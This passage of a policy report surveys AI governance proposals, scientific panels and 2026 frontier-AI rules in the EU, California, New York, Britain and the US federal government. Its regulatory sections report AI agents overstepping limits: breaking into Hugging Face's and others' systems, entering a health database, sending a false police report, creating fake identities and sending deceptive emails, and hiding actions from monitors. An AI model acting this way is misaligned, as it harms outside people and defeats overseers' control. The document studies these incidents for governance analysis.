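Others doubted that governments could regulate general AI. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued that no clear line separates it from ordinary software, so it would be unclear what a law should cover. He favoured open development instead. The legal scholar John McGinnis wanted the government to fund safe AI and not regulate the rest. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested that the government back promising teams and drop those that made little progress, as a venture capitalist would. Such funding would not have stopped a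 careless developer with its own money.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, proposed using AI to check compliance with treaties. A machine inspector could have full access to a country's secrets but be able to report only violations. In principle, this answers the United States' 2001 objection that biological weapons inspectors would expose commercial and military secrets. However, both sides would have to trust the inspector's software, which is a hard problem.

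The 2014 brief from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute argued for early preparation and also included longer-term ideas. Governments could keep a register of researchers in especially dangerous fields and subsidise safe virtual environments where developers would test new AI systems. Developing countries could receive safe technologies in return for setting up monitoring, much as countries without nuclear weapons receive help with nuclear power.

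### Criteria for a world with superintelligence

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) asked what any policy should achieve if superintelligence were coming this century. They did not design an institution. Because people disagree about values, they looked for changes of direction that most people could accept. They asked how the weight someone gives today to an aim such as economic equality should change in the new circumstances.

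They sorted their criteria under efficiency, allocation, population and process. Efficiency has four parts: reaching the benefits reasonably soon, making AI safe, avoiding chaos during the change, and "conditional stabilization". Conditional stabilization means somebody must be able to intervene in time if countries would otherwise fail to prevent a catastrophe. Possible means include a single world authority, intensive surveillance or the suppression of dangerous knowledge.

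Bostrom and colleagues' allocation criteria start from fairness. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the risk of superintelligence, so she should also share the gains. They also argue that generosity would be cheap. Paying 7.6 billion people $40,000 a year would cost about $300 trillion. That would be 5% of world output if output grew to about $6,000 trillion, or 75 times its 2017 level of $81 trillion. This growth would take a little over six doublings, which they thought advanced AI could bring about quickly.

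They also argued that almost everyone should want to agree in advance on sharing, because nobody knew who would develop superintelligence. Most people would prefer certain control over their own life to a 10% chance of controlling ten lives. This argument was stronger in 2016 than it is now, when a few American companies lead the field and have more reason to expect to win.

The criteria can conflict. An authority strong enough to prevent a catastrophe might also be strong enough to keep power indefinitely. Bostrom and colleagues warn that automated surveillance could let a regime rule without public support. They list stabilisation and a wide distribution of power as separate aims and leave the trade-off to whoever designs the institution.

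### A shortlist without AI

The Global Priorities Project, a group of researchers mostly based in Oxford, tried to choose among proposals more systematically. With money from Finland's foreign ministry and help from over 50 researchers and policymakers, it collected 107 ideas for reducing existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. Team members independently scored the ideas for difficulty, value and existing support. They took 17 ideas further, then six, and finally recommended three:

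- rules for research on solar radiation management, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight
- international plans and exercises for engineered pandemics
- more international attention to existential risks in general

None of the three ideas, nor any other shortlisted idea the report describes, was specific to AI, although the report names superintelligence as a possible existential risk. AI's immaturity only partly explains this, because solar radiation management was also immature. It existed mainly in computer models and received only about $11 million in research funding in 2013. But its outdoor tests would be visible and could affect neighbouring countries, and the UN Environment Programme was an obvious body to handle it. The selection rules probably counted against AI too, because the team removed ideas that mainly concerned one research community, and much AI safety work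 seemed to fit that description in 2016.

The team dropped other ideas for practical reasons. It judged that support for whistleblowers would be hard to provide responsibly, and that a forecasting body would be less useful than an organisation with a wider remit. Increased research funding was among the last six ideas, but the team dropped it after feedback from a workshop. The team included the idea of a UN centre for existential risk in its third recommendation, but warned that a weak office might make other agencies feel the problem was no longer their responsibility. It also acknowledged that a different group might have produced a different list.

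### What came back

Several of these ideas returned once models became more capable, usually in a weaker form. Wilson's proposal to register dangerous laboratories resembles the 2023 US executive order's requirement to report large training runs, though the order added a threshold, based on computation, that Wilson's proposal lacked. The role he proposed for a single body of experts is now divided between government institutes that test models and scientific panels that assess the evidence, but neither has the power to ban anything worldwide. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics is not binding, which is consistent with Wilson and Baum's description of the agency.

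Whistleblower protection, which the Global Priorities Project had dropped, became part of California's 2025 law on frontier AI. The Oxford brief's idea of exchanging technology for monitoring reappeared in proposals to share AI's benefits with countries that accept safety rules. Some later writers went further than Wilson's limit on the number of laboratories and called for a single international project or a ban.

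Later proposals usually cover AI on its own rather than in a combined treaty, and nanotechnology has largely dropped out of them. They place duties on developers or governments, whereas Wilson also wanted to discipline individual scientists. Few people have supported his idea of science courts.

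## Could a scientific panel do for AI what the IPCC did for climate?

Wilson's proposed treaty would have let experts ban a technology. A scientific panel only reports what researchers know and leaves decisions to governments. States give up little by supporting one, so it is among the easier institutions to create. It could still affect a race between developers by changing what they believe about the odds of disaster.

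Two such bodies now assess AI. Neither follows the IPCC's procedure, in which governments approve the summary line by line.

### The Commission on Frontier AI

In 2023, Ho and colleagues proposed an intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI, modelled on the IPCC, its counterpart for biodiversity (IPBES) and the panel that assesses ozone science. The commission's experts would study which dangerous abilities advanced systems might have, how regulation affects innovation and who receives the benefits. Experts disagreed even about whether AI could cause human extinction, and Ho and colleagues feared that such disagreement would prevent joint action. Some dangers might also require action before they materialised, which is difficult without agreement on where the technology is heading.

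The proposal for an AI commission treats the limited research on the risks of advanced AI as a likely obstacle. By comparison, the IPCC assessment it cites had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. The commission would have to help build the field by holding conferences, publishing research agendas and writing a shared conceptual framework, as IPBES had done.

The other problem was political pressure. If governments nominated the experts, as they do for the IPCC, those experts would have no mature discipline to help them resist it. Wide representation would make the commission more legitimate but might stop it from agreeing on anything useful. Ho and colleagues considered the aim worthwhile in most circumstances but doubted that a broadly representative commission could achieve it. They suggested that less formal panels might respond faster.

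### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is close to that less formal alternative. Countries asked for it at the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of Ho's co-authors. An interim version came out in May 2024. The first full edition followed in January 2025, ahead of a summit in France, according to the UK government's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*. Bengio's team published a short update on new capabilities in October 2025, another on safeguards in November, and the second full edition in February 2026.

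More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the content, so a government's nominee could object to a sentence but not block it. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that the report makes no specific policy recommendations.

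The 2025 edition also covered established harms such as bias and breaches of privacy. The 2026 edition concentrates on emerging risks from the most advanced systems and adds scenarios and forecasts, according to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins. Its main conclusion, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, is that AI abilities are improving rapidly and existing safety practices cannot keep up. When asked at a summit session what had changed since the previous edition, Bengio pointed to AI agents that work for long periods with internet access and login details, which makes them harder to supervise (Digital Watch, *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of*, 2026).

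Bengio and colleagues leave open how fast AI's abilities will grow by 2030, how much AI helps a novice make a biological weapon, and how likely loss of control is.

### The UN Panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, on the recommendation of an earlier UN advisory body. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while China, Russia and European countries voted in favour, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026).

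Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. Two come from the United States and two from China. Bengio co-chairs the Panel with Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The Panel must write a yearly report that is relevant to policy without prescribing it, and it can add short "thematic briefs" when it sees a need. The General Assembly excluded military AI from its work, so the Panel cannot assess one of the main reasons governments give for racing to develop AI.

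The Panel presents its yearly report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new UN meeting first held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It also considers the Dialogue's outcomes when planning further work, and it can accept new tasks from member states. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion and cannot make binding rules.

In its first report, a preliminary one written in about three months, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that developers set their own risk thresholds, with no standard tests or outside verification. It found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Policymakers therefore face an "evidence dilemma" because, if they wait for good evidence, it may arrive too late to act on. The Panel could not draw confident conclusions about AI's effect on jobs, the danger of deliberately caused pandemics,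 or how well existing governance measures work. A comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

The preliminary report had a mixed reception. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, praised its attention to the concentration of AI power but asked how the Panel guards against influence from its funders and its members' employers. The Panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth) but not the amounts they gave or the conditions they attached. One of the critics, Dignum, had sat on the advisory body that recommended creating the Panel.

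McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, doubts that the Panel can be non-political, because deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity involves political assumptions. There is some support for this in the Panel's report, which calls a UN-based platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists a promising option, despite the Panel's non-prescriptive mandate.

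| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | WMO and UNEP, 1988 | Bletchley summit, 2023 | UN General Assembly, 2025 |
| Main reports | Every five to seven years | About once a year | Once a year |
| Shorter work | Special reports | Updates | Thematic briefs |
| Approval of the text | Governments, for the summary | The experts themselves | The members themselves |
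| Main audience | UN climate talks | AI summits | Global Dialogue |

Bengio leads or co-leads both AI bodies, and the UN Panel cites the safety report for several of its central claims, including the evidence dilemma. Their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent groups would be.

### Speed

The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, according to the Panel. An IPCC assessment cycle could begin before such a rise and end years after it.

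Defenders of the panel model answer that reports can be shorter and more frequent, as the Panel has shown. The incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face took place between May and July 2026, and the Panel published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September. The brief found that more capable agents may be better at finding loopholes and hiding what they do, and that stopping the agents in this incident did not prove people could control stronger ones. It gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control.

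This speed leaves less time for checking. The Panel's brief came out as an unedited advance version, whereas the IPCC's reports are heavily reviewed. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, points out that the briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the yearly reports. Soon after an incident, a quick, provisional account is probably worth the risk of some errors, as long as the Panel corrects them.

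### Evidence inside companies

Anyone with the right instruments can measure carbon dioxide in the air, but much of the important evidence about frontier models is inside companies, which produced 91% of notable models in 2025. The law requires some disclosures, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Some methods of checking a model for deception also require access to its internal workings.

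Tucker and colleagues object that the Panel criticises developers for assessing themselves but relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. The objection is partly fair, but the Panel took several of its benchmark scores from Epoch AI, an independent research group.

The obvious remedy is better access. For its September brief, the Panel used disclosures from both companies and an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator. On the day the brief came out, UN Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged experts from frontier companies and safety institutes to work with the Panel, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). But all of this depends on the companies' consent, because neither body can compel a developer to hand over data. Reliable access would have to come from national laws or from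 testers with legal powers.

A panel can also recruit people who work in the industry. Four of the UN Panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The ozone regime also relied on industry experts, but chemical companies had substitutes to sell, while an AI company may only lose if a panel finds its models dangerous. Tucker and colleagues propose that members publish their financial interests and that a standing committee manage conflicts of interest. The IPCC has such a committee but keeps the disclosures confidential.

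### Thin science about the future

Climate scientists project warming from physics that they have tested for more than a century. AI researchers have no comparable theory that predicts which dangerous abilities a larger model will have, or whether it will follow its developers' instructions. Literature reviews cannot fill this gap because the necessary studies do not exist yet.

A scientific panel can help governments act under uncertainty if it shows them how uncertain each finding is. In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC expected that scientists would need at least another decade to detect the stronger greenhouse effect unequivocally in observations. Governments still adopted the climate convention two years later.

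The IPCC expresses uncertainty in standard terms such as "likely", which means a probability of at least 66%. The UN Panel's mandate includes recording scientific disagreements, but its preliminary report presents a "broad consensus" and adds that members need not endorse every point. Readers cannot tell which points members disagreed on. Tucker and colleagues recommend setting out competing views and grading confidence in each finding. For AI, where experts disagree about the largest risks, this would probably be more useful than a consensus that everyone can accept.

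### Government approval

When governments negotiated the UN Panel, they argued about how much influence they should have over it. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the Panel's administration, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides settled on a vague resolution that did not say how the Panel would set its rules of procedure. At the IPCC and IPBES, a meeting of all member governments sets such rules.

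Tucker and colleagues complained in July 2026 that it was unclear whether states could filter the Panel's findings. In September, the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) stated that the findings are not subject to UN review or approval. Governments still appoint the members, and the Dialogue's calendar sets the deadline for the yearly report.

The Panel's reports don't need government approval, so it can publish quickly and no country can delete an awkward sentence. The drawback is that governments haven't endorsed the results. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, voted against the Panel's appointment and can easily dismiss its reports. Ho and colleagues suggested that an AI commission could adopt line-by-line approval if legitimacy was its main concern.

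The climate and ozone regimes suggest that government approval of a report's text matters less than it seems. Four governments refused to "welcome" the IPCC's 2018 report even though governments had approved its summary line by line. The ozone assessments led to tighter controls without such approval, because the Montreal Protocol has a procedure for acting on them. Neither AI body reports to an institution with a similar procedure, and giving governments a vote on the text would not create one.

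### Influence on governments

There is clearer evidence that governments discuss these reports than that the reports have changed their decisions. PR Newswire (2026) announced that the latest safety report would inform the February summit in India, where Singapore's digital minister and the director of the UK's AI Security Institute discussed it with Bengio. Their discussion does not show that either government acted differently because of the report.

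The UN Panel may have influenced the call that Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched on 21 September 2026, the day the Panel released its brief. They asked for mandatory testing before release, shared reporting of serious incidents and work towards an international institution that could set standards. Leaders and senior officials from at least 18 other countries endorsed the call.

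The timing is weak evidence that the Panel caused this. The organisers must have gathered at least some of the endorsements before the brief came out, though they may have known of the Panel's July report or seen its later work in draft. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) refers to recent AI systems that got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities, which suggests that the incidents themselves prompted the leaders to act. The call is also a request rather than a law, and Asianet Newsable's list of endorsers does not include the United States or China.

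## Which rules and reviews do frontier developers face in 2026?

EU and California laws require frontier developers to assess their models' dangers themselves, disclose some of the results and report serious accidents. Neither requires a government test before release. The US federal government reviews some models before release, but companies can decline to take part. In June 2026, however, the federal government used export law to restrict two of Anthropic's models, and the company shut them down for everyone.

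| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Supervisor | The European Commission's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General | Department of Financial Services and Attorney General |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
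| Start | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission can also designate models below that figure. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the models' risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. They must also notify the Commission once they know they are developing such a model, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

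A code of practice sets out one way to meet these duties. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories and names Meta as the most prominent company that refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act and show its compliance some other way, and the Commission has told companies outside the code to expect more requests for information.

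Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to act in three stages:

1. It can demand documents from a developer.
2. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary.
3. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to add protections, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

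A developer that withholds information or access risks a fine of up to 1% of its turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher. For other breaches, the maximum is 3% of turnover, which would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. The Commission can also accept a developer's promises and make them legally binding, as it does in competition cases.

The AI Office prefers informal talks with developers and uses its formal powers when talks fail. It sent its first formal requests in late August. More than 30 companies had to explain their compliance with copyright rules and summarise their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In another set, the Office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release.

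OpenAI and Anthropic received requests for information after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Constantin (2026), citing a Euronews report, writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

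The case may depend on an exemption for research. Some lawyers believe that it puts testing before release outside the Act, and these accidents happened during such testing. Even so, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk properly, according to Bloomberg's sources. The duty to notify the Commission during development also suggests that legislators did not mean to ignore a model until its release, though sending a notice is much less demanding than testing safely.

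Staffing may limit the AI Office as much as the law does. Christoph describes the unit for the riskiest models as small and cites a recommendation to expand the staff supervising general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030.

### California's SB 53

California's threshold is ten times the EU's, and it counts the computation a developer uses to refine a model as well as the original training run. Most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires them to:

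- publish a safety framework, review it every year and follow it
- publish summaries of their risk assessments by the time they release a new model, including how far outside evaluators took part
- send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger

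The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties under the law and are exempt from its fines. Employees who assess or manage critical safety risks can report dangers to the authorities, and their employer may not punish them for it.

SB 53 turns a large developer's own promises into legal duties, because the state can fine the developer for breaking its framework. But the developer writes the framework and can weaken a promise later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The $1 million fine is also small, at 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest developer that could owe it.

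SB 53's definition of an incident also leaves out a lot. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company that lost control of its agents could therefore have an arguable case for not reporting it, even if they broke into another company's systems.

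In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this, and the Attorney General's office would not tell Fortune (2026) whether it was investigating.

### Lawsuits under older laws

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. He brought one claim under the state's law against unfair business practices and another for public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a whole community. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also accuses the company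 of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two OpenAI entities would together owe $400,000, though a court could count violations differently. The money probably matters less than the order Bonta wants, which would make OpenAI change how it develops and tests models. SB 53 provides only fines for a breach of its safety duties.

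Only the Attorney General can sue for those fines, so private groups have to sue under a different law. In November four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns the developer xAI) for unfair business practices. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites reports that AI agents entered an Australian health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories, according to Observator News' *Investigaţie deschisă asupra OpenAI de procurorul general al Californiei*.

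### Other states and Congress

New York and Illinois have followed California with their own frontier AI laws. New York's RAISE Act largely copies SB 53, including the revenue threshold, but developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident. The act also creates an office for frontier AI within the state's financial regulator, which has long supervised companies.

Congress could override all of these laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In 2025 President Trump signed an order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. But an order cannot repeal a state law, and Congress has not agreed on a replacement. The law firm Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would temporarily suspend some state rules.

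### Federal testing and review

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with individual companies. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated versions of the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements let CAISI examine models before and after release.

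On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered several agencies to design a further review, focused on hacking abilities. The agencies had 60 days to develop secret tests and set a threshold for a "covered frontier model". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models meet that threshold. Developers may then give the government up to 30 days of access before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026).

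The order gets its legal force from the president's authority over federal agencies. It places no duty on companies, and Tech Policy Press quotes a clause ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing".

On 4 August the White House showed the resulting framework to leading companies but declined to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) pieces together some of its contents from reports and sources. The framework apparently covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, without clearly defining either condition. Companies would submit models nearly ready for release, and the government would keep them in secure facilities. The framework may also limit how a company's own staff can use a model during the review, which would address a gap in many earlier proposals.

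Models with downloadable weights seem to fall outside the framework, including the Chinese models that most worry US officials. Some developers of downloadable models see this as a disadvantage, because customers may prefer models that the government has reviewed.

Critics object mainly to the secrecy. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who thinks secret, voluntary rules are no way to regulate such an important technology. There is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train models to pass them. Not telling the public which kinds of models the review covers or who receives early access seems much harder to justify.

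Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Companies can refuse the review, but by August they had seen what the government could do without their consent.

### The restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Someone had reportedly found a way past the models' protections that gave access to their full hacking abilities. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from other users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone late that evening (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

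Two weeks later the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Forlini reports that the government and Anthropic strengthened the models' security before the company made them available again.

The letter rests on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Export regulations also let the department demand a licence if a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds several reasons to doubt that these powers stretch so far:

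- Earlier rules covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but the letter treats the model itself as controlled technology.
- The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export.
- Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which it would hardly need if the department already had it.
- The military intelligence rule names particular countries, while the letter covered foreigners from everywhere.

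An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has challenged the letter in court.

The episode showed that the US government can get a frontier model taken offline within hours. But export law controls who receives a technology, regardless of whether it is safe. The same letter would not have stopped American employees from running a dangerous test inside the company, which is how the Hugging Face incident began.

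| Federal arrangement | Legal basis | What a company can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing | Agreement with each company | To sign |
| June order and August framework | President's authority over agencies | The whole review |
| Export restriction | 2018 export law and its regulations | Nothing, unless a court overturns it |

In practice, the measure in the last row affects the other two. A company that turns down a voluntary review now has to consider that the Commerce Department might send it a letter as well. On the day the department eased the restriction on Mythos 5, another developer announced that it was limiting its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

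### Company frameworks and the Joint Commitment

Most leading developers wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. These usually contain the "if-then" commitments described earlier. Anthropic's original 2023 policy went further, committing the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitments to pause unilaterally, arguing that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while others continued.

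This is the reasoning of the prisoner's dilemma, and it may well be correct. It also means a framework is least reliable when competition is strongest. SB 53 does not solve this problem, because it holds a company to its current framework but lets the company publish a weaker one.

On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with President Trump. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and release frontier models should have four layers of control:

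1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it acts as its developer intends) during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

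The layers resemble those banks use. They also apply during training, the stage at which the EU's powers are in dispute. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a means of enforcing it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the agreement as a start.

The signatories met administration officials on 3 December and set dates, which CNA reported:

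| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Dates make the promise easier to check, since it is clear whether a company has an auditor on 1 January. The auditor's quality is much harder to judge, especially as each company hires its own. State law may help enforce the promise. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, so a company that lied about its controls could be fined, even though the commitment itself includes no fines.

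### Britain and China

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests frontier models before and after release. It has no legal power to demand access, so it relies on companies' cooperation, as CAISI does. Its strength is technical expertise, which most governments lack.

The institute's tests in July 2026 also showed that evaluators can cause accidents. Nolan reports that two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some protections. It is now building network controls and live monitoring, which a regulator might reasonably require of any company running the same kind of test.

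Under rules from 2023, China requires a company to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The assessment mainly covers political and other forbidden content, and the rules do not apply to models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public in China.

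### Tasks that nobody performs yet

Of the seven tasks that Maas and Villalobos identified for an international institution, these arrangements mostly attempt enforcement, each only within its own territory. Policy coordination is weak, as the tenfold difference between the EU and California thresholds shows. Government testers from the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and elsewhere work on common methods through an international network, but they have no common rules to apply.

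No institution coordinates the response to an emergency either. When an American company's agent enters an Australian database, the company may have to report to several authorities, but none of them is responsible for stopping similar agents elsewhere. SB 53 includes a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that could support joint research on safe AI, but that part takes effect only if California provides the money. None of these rules gives countries without frontier developers a share of the benefits.

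The largest gap is that these fines do not apply to racing itself, so they cannot make restraint worthwhile. They apply to missing reports, false statements and inadequate precautions. Developers also cannot use the reports to confirm that a rival is holding back, partly because the most sensitive ones are confidential. In the United States, a company that files its reports and follows its own framework may still train as large a model as it can afford.

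## Should a government agency, an industry-funded body or private verifiers test models before release?

No American law requires a frontier developer to let outsiders test a model before release. Three proposals from 2026 would give outsiders a say in whether a model is safe enough to release. One is a federal agency that could block a release, like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Another is a body funded by the industry and supervised by the government, like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. The third is a market of private verifiers licensed by the government, as in the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress. Congress has enacted none of them.

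### Aviation certification and the 737 MAX

An airliner may not carry passengers until the FAA has approved its design. The manufacturer and the agency first agree on which safety rules apply, including special conditions for new features. The manufacturer must then use calculations, ground tests and test flights to show that the design meets each rule. A failure that would destroy the aircraft should have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. The FAA can also ground an aircraft it has already approved.

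The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough engineers to check everything itself, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to make findings on its behalf. Boeing's employees did much of this work for the 737 MAX. The aircraft's new software, called MCAS, pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was pointing too steeply upward. During development, Boeing let the software move part of the tail about four times as far as first planned, and some of the responsible FAA officials did not learn of the change. Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within seconds.

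Two 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but let it keep flying. The agency grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, later than most other countries. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the aircraft's software.

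The FAA had the power to block the 737 MAX but knew too little about the plane's software to see a reason to do so. An AI agency would start with even less knowledge, because nobody can calculate a failure rate for a frontier model.

### Amodei's plan

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argued in June 2026 that transparency laws were no longer enough. Anthropic had supported such laws because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew quite what to test for, and rules written too early might have missed the real dangers. Amodei now compared frontier models to aircraft, cars and drugs, which are essential but can kill many people if companies design them badly. He wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a release if outside testing found an unacceptable risk in one of four areas:

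- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control
- automated AI research that could speed up the other three

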